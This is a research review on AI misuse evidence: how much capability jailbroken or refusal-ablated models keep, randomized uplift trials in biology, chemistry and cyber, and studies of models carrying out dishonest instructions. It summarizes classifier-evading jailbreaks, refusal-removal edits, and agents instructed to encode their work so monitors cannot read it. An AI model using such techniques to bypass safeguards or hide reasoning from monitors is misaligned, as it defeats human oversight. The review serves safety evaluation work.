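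The attack with the 91% tax repeatedly rewrites the request until the model answers, and it was one of only two attacks that Souly and colleagues had found to produce good answers. The results probably differ because the studies asked different kinds of question. A maths problem has one right answer, which a small change in wording can alter, and Nikolić and colleagues saw large losses in accuracy even after instructing the attacking model to leave the question itself alone. An attacker can reword a request for a persuasive scam email a good deal and still get a useful one. Accuracy on maths may therefore overstate how much this kind of attack damages more open-ended work.

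Most jailbreaks reduced the accuracy of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 about as much as that of the 8-billion-parameter version. In 2025, it was therefore reasonable to expect many jailbreaks to keep producing poor answers as models grew.

### Stronger models lose less

A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found otherwise in the company's own models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, they applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had been attacking real safeguards, and 19 of them encoded the request. The models answered multiple-choice questions from five tests of biology and other science. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, since a serious attacker would do the same.

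The jailbreak tax is the share of its original score that a model loses when jailbroken. Haiku 4.5 scored 64.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and averaged 39.1% when jailbroken. Its absolute loss was 64.6 − 39.1 = 25.5 percentage points, so its jailbreak tax, the relative loss, was 25.5/64.6, or 39.5%.

The table shows scores on three of the five tests, both without a jailbreak and averaged over the 28 jailbreaks. WMDP covers biological knowledge relevant to weapons, and CloningScenarios has questions about multi-step laboratory work with DNA.

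| Model | GPQA Diamond | WMDP, biology | CloningScenarios | Average relative loss, all five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% → 39.1% | 82.2% → 55.1% | 57.6% → 39.7% | 33% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% → 51.4% | 85.5% → 73.8% | 63.6% → 44.7% | 24% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% → 56.6% | 86.4% → 77.8% | 66.7% → 48.4% | 19% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% → 68.5% | 88.5% → 82.4% | 75.8% → 62.7% | 12% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% → 70.9% | 88.7% → 83.5% | 75.8% → 62.7% | 11% |
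| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% → 87.3% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 8% |

The average relative loss fell from 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, a setting that lets the model reason at length before it answers. The average absolute loss fell from 20.4 to 7.1 points. Opus 4.6 lost about 11% without the extra thinking, so some of the improvement came from that setting. Most of the 7.7% came from CloningScenarios, which probably has only 33 questions, judging by the scores. On the other four tests, the average relative loss was about 3.5%.

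These figures may understate how badly the small model did, because guessing would get 25% of GPQA's four-option questions right. Haiku 4.5 lost 64% of its advantage over guessing, and Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost 8%.

For misuse, the score a jailbroken model still achieves matters more than the percentage it lost to the jailbreak. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking outscored an ordinary Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests.

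Better decoding explains much of the trend. Zhu and colleagues read transcripts from three of the models and found that Opus 4.5 could decipher several codes that Haiku 4.5 could not, and that models which decoded a question correctly were much more likely to answer it correctly. Jailbreaks that added more text also tended to reduce accuracy more. A model has to carry out a complicated jailbreak's instructions before it can start on the real question, and a model that is good at following instructions has more ability left over for that question.

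This may also be why the larger Llama models showed no such improvement. A capable model can reverse a code, but it can't recover a detail that an attacker removed while rewriting the question. The two studies used different models and ways of asking, so none of this is certain. Zhu and colleagues scored each model on every question, so any remaining refusals would have counted as wrong answers and made the loss look larger.

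An average over 28 jailbreaks counts attacks that would fail in practice as much as those that would work. Anthropic screens conversations with some of its models using classifiers, which are separate models that look for harmful content, and most of the jailbreaks rarely got past them. One automated attack, which searches for text that misleads the classifiers, evaded them on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests. Under this attack, the three protected models lost less than 5% of their accuracy, and Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost only about 2%. Versions that were better at evading the classifiers did not reduce accuracy any more than the others.

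Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models, and they used harmless questions as a stand-in for harmful ones. They assume the losses would carry over to harmful questions, which is plausible when the questions cover the same biology. But writing out a correct procedure is harder than choosing among four answers, and their main tests did not require models to write one.

### Reasoning and long tasks

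Jailbreaks damaged reasoning more than recall. Zhu and colleagues measured how much reasoning a test requires by comparing the models' scores with and without reasoning before they answered. Reasoning raised scores by 25 points on GPQA Diamond but only 1 point on WMDP. Averaged over the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP.

For the three strongest models, ranking the five tests by how much reasoning they require gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the share of the score lost. Haiku 4.5 lost about a third of its score on every test, probably because it often failed to decode the question. Five tests are too few to establish a link between reasoning and loss, and the tests also differ in subject and length. Nikolić and colleagues found that the jailbreak tax did not rise steadily from school maths to competition maths, so difficulty alone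 doesn't seem to determine it.

A jailbreak might hurt performance more on long tasks, because errors accumulate. Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must go right, and a jailbreak lowers the model's reliability on each step from 98% to 96%. The chance of finishing the task falls from 67% to 44%. That is a relative loss of about a third, though a test of single steps would show a loss of only 2%. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes would finish more often.

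A preliminary experiment by Zhu and colleagues is consistent with this. They tested a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 on 30 open-ended biology tasks that involved using tools and delegating work to other agents. The model scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Under nine jailbreaks, its score fell by an average of 40% in relative terms, to about 35%. On the question-and-answer tests, the same model's losses had been 8% to 15%.

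The individual losses ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%, so the average is a poor guide to what a particular attacker would face. Five of the nine jailbreaks required the agent to keep its work encoded so that a monitor couldn't read it. The agent often lapsed into plain text, following the instruction in between 27.5% and 76.5% of its turns, depending on the encoding. An agent that never lapsed might have lost more. On the other hand, the researchers had adapted jailbreaks designed for single questions, and an attacker could design better ones for agents. The attack that was best at evading classifiers did badly here, apparently because its added text distracted the agent from its task. Zhu and colleagues expect someone targeting agents to fix that.

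### Willing but unable

A model edited to remove its refusals can be given a request directly, without a code or fictional scenario that would take up some of its capacity. It can still fail, either because the edit damaged it or because it never had the ability.

In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) separated ability from refusal by editing three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, Alibaba's family of programming models. They asked each model to rewrite 70 safe programs to contain a well-known type of database flaw, with three attempts at each program before the edit and three after. Such flawed programs could help researchers train software to detect the flaw. Three automatic tools searched the results for it, and two of the researchers checked whatever the tools flagged.

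| Model and programs | Refused, before → after the edit | Succeeded, before → after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, longer programs | 0% → 2% | 32% → 25% |
| 3 billion, short programs | 7% → 0% | 50% → 48% |
| 7 billion, longer programs | 73% → 0% | 22% → 90% |
| 7 billion, short programs | 5% → 0% | 94% → 89% |
| 14 billion, longer programs | 100% → 0% | 0% → 88% |
| 14 billion, short programs | 100% → 0% | 0% → 97% |

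The smallest model rarely refused even before the edit, yet it still failed at least half the time. It sometimes copied out the safe program and added a comment, or changed the wrong part, and removing refusals couldn't fix those failures. The largest model had looked completely incapable because it refused every request, but after the edit it did the task about nine times in ten.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, the edit raised the attempt rate much more than the success rate per attempt. Before the edit, the model attempted 27% of the longer programs and succeeded in 81% of those attempts, for an overall success rate of 22%. Afterwards it attempted all of them and succeeded in 90%.

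Carleo and colleagues conclude that a model's ability depends on its size once its refusals are bypassed. Their results support this between 3 and 7 billion parameters, but the 14-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion one on longer programs. They studied only one model family and one easy type of flaw, and they ran compressed versions of the models, which may have lowered the smallest model's performance the most. A harder task would presumably need a larger model.

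### A security result that is easy to misread

Young also warns that a model that complies with a request may not be competent to carry it out, citing an experiment from *Ablating Safety* (Isaac and Gervais, 2026) in which removing refusals raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but a security-task score only from 0.46 to 0.50. These figures don't show that the model agreed to far more harmful tasks and then did them badly, because the experiment measured something else.

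The task score covers 30 legitimate defensive tasks, such as repairing insecure code, while unsafe compliance covers 10 separate harmful requests. A response counted as unsafe if it didn't refuse and used the language of instructions, whether or not the instructions would have worked. Both scores are averages over three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, so the rise in unsafe compliance is about 11 more unsafe responses out of the 30 responses to harmful requests.

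The original models refused only 17% of the defensive tasks, so the edit also had few refusals to remove. The edited models refused 11%. If a refusal earns nothing, answering another 6% of the tasks could add at most about 0.06 to the score, so a gain of 0.04 is close to what we would expect if competence hadn't changed. Removing a random direction from the models' activations reduced refusals on these tasks just as much. In an earlier pilot with fewer prompts, the task scores of all three Qwen models fell by 0.08 to 0.12 after refusal removal.

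Training the models on 240 examples of defensive work raised the task score much further, to 0.87, with unsafe compliance at only 0.13. Some of that gain may come from learning what the scoring rules rewarded. When Isaac and Gervais tested four repaired programs by running them, the trained models passed half the time, and the original and edited models each passed a quarter of the time. The experiment is good evidence that refusing less is different from performing better. It doesn't show how well an edited model performs a harmful task, because nobody graded the harmful answers for quality.

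### Is the damage a side effect of careless editing?

In *Surgical Refusal Ablation*, Cristofano (2026) blames much of the damage in edited models on imprecise edits. The refusal direction can also contain signals related to code, logic or writing style, and removing the whole direction weakens those too. Cristofano separated out some of these signals before editing five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The edited models refused at most 2% of harmful requests, and their predictions on ordinary text barely changed.

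The standard edit and the more precise one differed most in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Both eliminated its refusals, but its next-word probabilities shifted by 2.09 after the standard edit and 0.04 after the precise one, on a measure where 0 means no change. The standard edit did less harm in other models. A 3-billion-parameter Mistral model predicted Wikipedia text about equally well after either edit.

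Cristofano measured how well the edited models predicted the text of maths and programming exercises, not whether they could still solve problems. He reported this only for the precise edit, so there is no direct evidence that the standard edit damaged these models' maths or programming ability. Young found that an edited model can lose ability even when its first-word probabilities stay close to the original's, so a small shift in those probabilities is weak evidence that nothing else has changed.

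Other results suggest that large losses of capability are avoidable. Carleo and colleagues' two larger models wrote valid code at least 95% of the time after being edited. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed safeguards by fine-tuning, and three of the four OpenAI models they checked kept roughly the same scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam. Such an exam can miss other damage, though, such as the weaker instruction following of Panfilov and colleagues' edited attackers, which could matter more in a long task.

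### Risk estimates that count on weak answers

In a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release, a developer may argue that jailbreaks reduce a model's capabilities too much for it to be dangerous. Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on this argument unless someone has measured the loss for the particular model, jailbreak and task. A figure from one model can be badly wrong for another. Applying Haiku 4.5's 39.5% loss to Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking would predict a jailbroken score of 56% on GPQA Diamond, but the measured average was 87%.

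Capability loss should be measured under the attacks that work best against the system, since attackers don't choose jailbreaks at random. For an open-weight model, the comparison should include copies edited to remove refusals, which may have lost no ability that matters for the task. A low score from a model that is still refusing doesn't measure its ability, as was the case with the 14-billion-parameter programming model.

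Treating every compliant answer as dangerous would be just as wrong, because it would exaggerate the risk from weak models. The 3-billion-parameter version of that model complied with nearly everything but failed at a textbook exercise. The drop in performance on long agent tasks may also be real protection for now, but the evidence is one preliminary experiment with jailbreaks that nobody had optimised for agents.

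Developers can test a model's underlying ability directly on a helpful-only version. Outside researchers usually can't do this with commercial models. Nikolić and colleagues asked developers to let researchers use such versions to measure the jailbreak tax on harmful tasks instead of school maths.

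## Do AI models help novices with dangerous tasks?

AI models clearly help novices with the parts of dangerous work that people do at a computer, but it is less certain how much they help at a laboratory bench. In one study, novices with access to models answered hard biology questions correctly more than three times as often as novices who had only the internet. In the largest laboratory trial, access to models did not significantly change how many novices finished the work. But very few people in either group finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

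These trials come closer to measuring harm than refusal rates or exam scores do, because a person has to turn the model's answers into a result. But nearly all of them compare working with a model to working without one, so they can't show how much of the benefit would disappear if the same model refused more often.

### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial is a randomised controlled trial, like those used to test drugs. Researchers randomly assign people to groups and give them all the same task. One group can use an AI model, while the control group has only the internet, so the comparison shows what the model adds to internet access. Random assignment should make the groups similar in talent and motivation, so a large enough difference in their results can be attributed to the model.

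The usual measure is the risk ratio, which is the share of people who succeed with the model divided by the share who succeed without it. In a 2026 trial by the research organisation Active Site, 4 of 77 people with models completed the main sequence of tasks, and so did 5 of 76 people without them:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{4/77}{5/76} = \frac{0.0519}{0.0658} = 0.79$$

A ratio of 1 would mean that models made no difference. Taken at face value, 0.79 means access to models made people about a fifth less likely to succeed, but two more successes in that group would have raised the ratio to 1.18. The 95% confidence interval, or the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut people's chances of success by three-quarters or more than doubled them.

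A trial of whether AI helps novices can go wrong if it has too few participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also warns about control participants who secretly use AI and developers who update their models during the trial. Even a sound result applies only to the model, task and kind of user tested.

### Early trials of planning

The first trials asked people to write plans, which is cheaper and safer than asking them to carry anything out. RAND, a policy research organisation, published one in 2024 in which small teams planned biological attacks, some with the internet alone and others also with a language model from the summer of 2023. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), the viability of the two groups' plans did not differ significantly.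 Around the same time, OpenAI ran a trial with 100 biology experts and students. Those with GPT-4 gave slightly more accurate answers than those without, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the design of Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. On average, plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group's, but this doesn't mean that people became 2.53 times as likely to obtain a weapon.

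Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that the model gives enough help to require stricter safeguards under the company's own policy, and it released the model with those safeguards. In groups this small, one or two unusually able participants can change the average substantially.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes Active Site's attempt to find out whether a good plan leads to success in a laboratory. Active Site recruited 153 people from the Boston area, most of them undergraduates and none with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Half were studying biological sciences, so many knew some of the theory.

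The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. The five tasks simulated producing a virus from its genetic sequence, with a virus that does not cause disease. The main steps were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Participants received goals but no methods, and nobody helped them.

All participants had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group. One group could then use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off. The control group's devices blocked AI tools, and only four of its members later admitted to using AI occasionally. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

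About one person in seventeen completed the main sequence, with no significant difference between the groups with and without AI models. None of the individual tasks showed a significant difference among all participants either, although the group with models did better on four of the five. The largest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. People with models also succeeded about six days earlier.

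Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference in growing cells was statistically significant, at 80% against 63%. That comparison is less trustworthy than it looks because people decided whether to keep attending after they learned which group they were in, so those who stayed may differ in ways that random assignment would have balanced.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the evidence from all five tasks in one statistical analysis. They estimated that models would make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. By this estimate, there is about an 86% chance that models help at all. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it carries less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance. Still, it suggests that these models are unlikely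 to make novices much more than 2.6 times as likely to succeed, on average, at these tasks.

The group with models also made more partial progress. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps and, for 21 of them, found that a larger share of this group reached that step. More of these people began each task, and they tended to get further before stopping. With more time, some of them might have finished, or they might have become stuck at the same difficult steps as everyone else.

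The trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the group with models to complete the sequence, and a panel of experts and forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the control group's actual success rate, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds only about 36% of the time. The lack of a significant difference in the main result therefore doesn't show that the models had no effect.

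The tasks were also easier in some ways than a real attempt would be. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they completed the steps separately instead of as one continuous project. The results are better evidence about laboratory skills than about anyone's chance of making a weapon.

### Bad advice or inexperienced hands?

People soon disagreed about why so few participants had succeeded. One explanation is tacit knowledge, which is skill gained through practice that is hard to put into words. A novice may follow correct written instructions and still fail because they don't know what a healthy sample looks like or how steady their hand must be. If that was the main obstacle, a better chatbot might not help much. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which suggests that people needed to watch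 someone do the work.

Bad advice is another possible explanation. Researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio re-examined the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They focused on the DNA task, which begins with choosing components, a step that can be done entirely at a computer. The original analysis had recorded 56 people in the group with models as requesting the right components. Only 12 of them completed the task, so it looked as though most had failed in the lab work.

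The notebooks showed that many of those 56 people had requested several components, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had a design that could have worked in their final attempt. The success rate at the bench was therefore as high as 41% (12 of 29), compared with 21% (12 of 56) under the original count.

In the conversations, the models had often given incorrect advice at this stage. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and work better with badly written prompts. They expect more uplift in a trial with newer models.

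The reanalysis can't confirm that prediction, though it is reasonable. The 29 people who chose correctly may have been more careful or better informed, in which case the others would have succeeded less than 41% of the time even with a working design. The new counts also cover only the group with models, so the researchers would have to recheck the control group's notebooks in the same way to explain the small difference between the groups. A model that gives correct advice in a test may still give a confused novice an answer to the wrong question.

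In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue against relying on inexperience as a defence. They argue that “tacit knowledge” covers skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to adjust a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They think the simplest kinds of biological misuse require only foundational skills, so lacking the hardest forms of tacit knowledge would not prevent such misuse.

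Jia and colleagues cite as evidence the 131,500 biology degrees that American universities awarded in 2022 and the thousands of students who enter an annual competition in engineering biological systems. But most of those students had teachers, teammates and a working laboratory, and a lone novice would lack some of these.

The Active Site trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the control group learned to grow cells without a teacher or AI, although the researchers had expected the need for tacit knowledge to make this difficult. But hardly anyone in either group completed the whole sequence in eight weeks. The two sides now disagree about which skills a dangerous project requires, and no trial that uses harmless substitutes can settle that completely.

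### Harder questions at a computer

The benefit is much clearer on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems relevant to both research and misuse. SecureBio ran the study with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without them. Another 47 people, who could program, worked on longer problems, some groups with models and others with only the internet. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

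Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They describe that interval as one for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer, $p/(1-p)$, instead of its probability, $p$. They also estimate that accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. If it went from 5% to 18%, for example, the two ratios would be

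$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{0.18}{0.05} = 3.6, \qquad \text{odds ratio} = \frac{0.18/0.82}{0.05/0.95} \approx 4.2$$

So 4.16 is probably the odds ratio, and accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5. That is still a large effect, though even with models the novices answered most questions incorrectly.

Novices with models sometimes outscored experts. On a test of practical virology knowledge, they scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without models and 22.2% for experts who had the internet but no AI. But on a test of molecular biology, the experts scored 32.5% and the novices with models scored 25.3%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so these results don't mean that the novices were more capable than the experts in general.

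One task showed no benefit from using models. On a long virology problem, people without models scored 58.2% and people with them 53.4%. The researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper, which the models didn't receive. They suspect that this removed most of the models' advantage, because finding the right source would otherwise have been the hard part. A mistake in the participants' instructions and some refusals by the models also make this result hard to interpret.

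In many cases the novices would have done better by copying the model's answer. The best model alone scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, almost twice the score of novices who used models. On another set of biology questions, it scored 60.5%, while those novices scored 42.2%. About half of the participants expressed uncertainty when different models disagreed, and some presumably chose the wrong answer or replaced a correct one with their own. On one test of short, open-ended questions, however, novices who used models did better than the models alone.

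The study's most widely quoted figure about safeguards is weaker evidence than it sounds. The summary reports that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty obtaining information relevant to misuse, but the fuller account says that 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming safeguards. The researchers apparently got this number by using a language model to sort participants' written comments, and someone who never met a refusal would have had no reason to mention one. The result suggests that safeguards rarely got in the way of these questions in mid-2025, but it doesn't show that nine in ten people could have got past a model that kept refusing.

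The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similarly large effect on written protocols. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as with the internet alone. AISI tested this in a real laboratory, so it did not judge feasibility only by how convincing the protocols looked.

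### Attack plans from 527 teams

Gupta and colleagues ran a much larger trial, which tested an unreleased Amazon model. In it, 527 "red teams", apparently of one person each, planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks in invented scenarios. Most participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field. Experts rated every plan without knowing whether the participant had used the model, and nobody carried out any part of a plan.

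The trial had three groups in each of the four areas. The control group planned with ordinary internet search, and the treatment group planned with the model from the start. A crossover group planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Gupta and colleagues could therefore measure whether the model helped people write a new plan and whether it helped them improve an existing one.

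The study counted uplift as "material" only if the model improved a rating by at least 10% of its range, which is 10 percentage points for an estimated chance of success. The improvement also had to be statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, and it had to appear in both new and revised plans. No group spent a second day revising without the model, so some of the improvement in revised plans could have come from the extra day. Because new plans had to improve too, the extra day alone is less likely to have produced a positive result.

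| Area | Instruction rated expert-level or better | Experts' estimated chance of delivering the weapon | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | No |

Only the radiological plans met the standard. In the chemical area, experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level about as often as in the radiological area, yet the model did not produce material uplift. People may have found enough of the same information through ordinary search. In biology, experts rated the model's instruction much lower, so the trial provides less evidence about what a stronger model could do there.

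Experts estimated the chances of success by reading plans, and their estimates for these plans are lower than "expert-level" might suggest. Some may still be too high, because a plan that reads well can fail for reasons nobody notices on paper.

### What developers find in their own trials

Developers' own trials use newer models, but most involve trained scientists instead of novices. In April 2026, Anthropic published a trial of Claude Mythos Preview in which biologists with PhDs, but no background in weapons, had 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked the protocols for 18 critical failures, any of which would have ruined the procedure.

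The 12 people who used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures in their protocols, compared with 6.6 for ten people who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than six people with only the internet. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one had two critical failures. Anthropic had said in advance that it would consider an average below 1.8 notable.

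Working alone, the model averaged 4.0 critical failures over five attempts, about the same as the people it assisted. As in the Scale AI study, the people added little to what the model could already do. They may have added more when they had to recognise a bad idea, but this trial didn't separate those situations.

Anthropic ran a smaller chemistry trial for Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026. It gave seven chemists with PhDs a helpful-only version of the model and three others only the internet. The people with the model did significantly better, though three people is a very small comparison group. Anthropic observed that the model performed better when the user had more expertise, so the result may not apply to novices, who might get less from the same model.

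Some experts who tested Mythos Preview had the opposite impression, that a model helps users most with subjects they know little about. One of them cautioned that people may just be worse at noticing errors outside their own subject. Later tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 support that warning. Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught its errors more often, while others carried the errors forward. A group of Anthropic's fellows with science backgrounds designed plans that reviewers considered only marginally feasible. Anthropic described no internet-only control group for these tests, so the results are weak evidence of how much the model helped.

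Other recent tests have the same limitation. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's account of an exercise in which two leading experts used a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI calls "railfree". They gave it simple, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker without specialised knowledge, and found it weak at coming up with new biological threats. The exercise gives some evidence about the model's creativity, but less about how much it would help a real novice, because an expert pretending to be a novice can still recognise a wrong answer.

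As a precaution, Anthropic treats its recent models as though they could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, though it says it is hard to be fully confident that they can. No trial has shown novices making such weapons with a model's help. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges the company to expand its tests with people and to have outsiders assess the risk.

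### Trials in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity has an advantage over biology for this kind of research because participants can attack a practice system, and researchers can see whether the attack worked without relying on experts' opinions of a plan. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned a randomised trial of this kind. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes the trial, in which 157 participants attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026.

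The trial is about non-expert attackers. They may not know which tool to ask for or why an attempt failed, and tests of a model working alone can miss these problems. Like most of the biology trials, this one measures the effect of access to AI.

### Why the results differ

A risk ratio depends heavily on how often the control group succeeds, so ratios of about 4 in one trial and 1.4 in another don't necessarily mean that models helped three times as much in the first. In the Active Site trial, 55.3% of the control group learned to grow cells, so even if everyone with models had succeeded, the ratio could not have exceeded 1/0.553, or about 1.8. Scale AI's control group answered only about 5% of questions correctly, so its ratio could have reached about 20. In percentage points, the two effects are close: 13.5 points for growing cells and a little over 12 points for answering questions.

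How much a model helps also depends on the task. A model can fully answer a written question, but in a laboratory it can only advise, and the person has to notice what is happening and describe it. In the Active Site trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image. Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that AI helps researchers less with laboratory work than with other parts of their job.

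The trials also tested models from different periods. RAND's early study used models from 2023, and the Active Site and Scale AI studies mostly used models from the first half of 2025. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from late 2025, found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. A trial that takes a year to run, analyse and publish will therefore report on models well behind the newest ones. Its results are better evidence of what limits people than of how much the latest model would help them.

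How much prompting skill matters is less clear. The Scale AI participants did worse than the models they were using, which suggests they used the models badly. In the Active Site trial, though, people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Heavy use may reflect skill in some people and desperation in others, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit from better prompting. To find out, a trial would have to teach prompting to a randomly chosen group of participants.

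### Has any trial changed only compliance?

To learn how much compliance contributes to misuse, researchers would have to compare people using an ordinary model with people using a version that has the same knowledge but doesn't refuse. None of these trials made that comparison cleanly.

| Trial | What differed between the groups | State of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Several models, or internet only | Classifiers off |
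| Zhang and colleagues | Several models, or internet only | Ordinary safeguards on |
| Gupta and colleagues, main trial | One unreleased model, or internet only | Before the added safeguards |
| Gupta and colleagues, retest | The same kind of comparison | After the added safeguards |
| Anthropic, virology | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, or internet only | Mythos Preview was helpful-only |

After Amazon's main trial found uplift in the radiological area, the company trained the model further on adversarial examples and updated its content filter. A follow-up test under the same framework found that the model no longer exceeded the limits. This is evidence that safeguards can remove measured uplift without a new model. But the company changed the training and the filter together, and the extra training might have altered the model's capabilities as well as which requests it refused. A small change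 can also move a result from just above a limit to just below it, and Gupta and colleagues don't report the size of the change.

Anthropic describes only the Mythos Preview version as helpful-only, so the group using it may have done better than the Opus 4.6 group because the model had more knowledge, because it refused fewer requests, or both.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared two AI models while keeping everything else the same. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave everyone the same harmless programming task. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A misuse trial could use this design to compare the ordinary and helpful-only versions of a single model, and add a group with only internet access.

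Suppose 5% of people succeed with only the internet, 8% with the ordinary model and 17% with the helpful-only version. The helpful-only version then adds 12 percentage points, and the ordinary model's refusals prevent 9 of them. If the researchers had tested only the internet and the helpful-only version, as developers usually do, they would have measured the 12-point increase but not how much of it the refusals prevent.

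Finding a suitable pair of models is difficult. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version in its trials of Mythos 5 and did not directly compare it with the final model, though it expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar. The helpful-only version also sometimes refused or underperformed on harmful biology tasks. With an open-weight model, researchers could compare the original with a copy edited to stop refusing, but they would first have to check that the edit had not damaged the copy's ability to follow instructions.

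The trial would also need about 210 people in each of the two groups with models to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 8% and 17% at the usual significance level. That is nearly three times as many as in each group of the Active Site trial. Eight weeks of laboratory work on that scale would be very expensive, so a first attempt would probably use tasks people can do at a computer.

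## What happens when people give harmful tasks to compliant models?

In experiments, AI models carried out most dishonest instructions, while people who received the same instructions refused most of them. AI developers have also caught spies, propagandists and scammers using their models, along with scientists whose research could have supported biological weapons. Many of these users got help by hiding their purpose or splitting up the work. This evidence covers what people ask for and which requests models comply with, whereas uplift trials measure what people can achieve with a model.

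### A cheating task with four ways to take part

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues gave people an easy chance to cheat. Participants privately watched ten die rolls and reported the results, earning one cent for each reported 1, two cents for each 2, and so on. Honest participants earned about 35 cents on average, while reporting a 6 every time earned 60. The stakes are tiny, but other studies have found that cheating on this task predicts real behaviour such as fare-dodging.

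In the first experiment, 597 people took part in one of four ways. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the rest had a computer program do it.

| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Rules | Told the program what to report for each of the six results | About 75% |
| Examples | Trained the program on one of three sets of reports: honest, sometimes inflated, or always 6 | About 50% |
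| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

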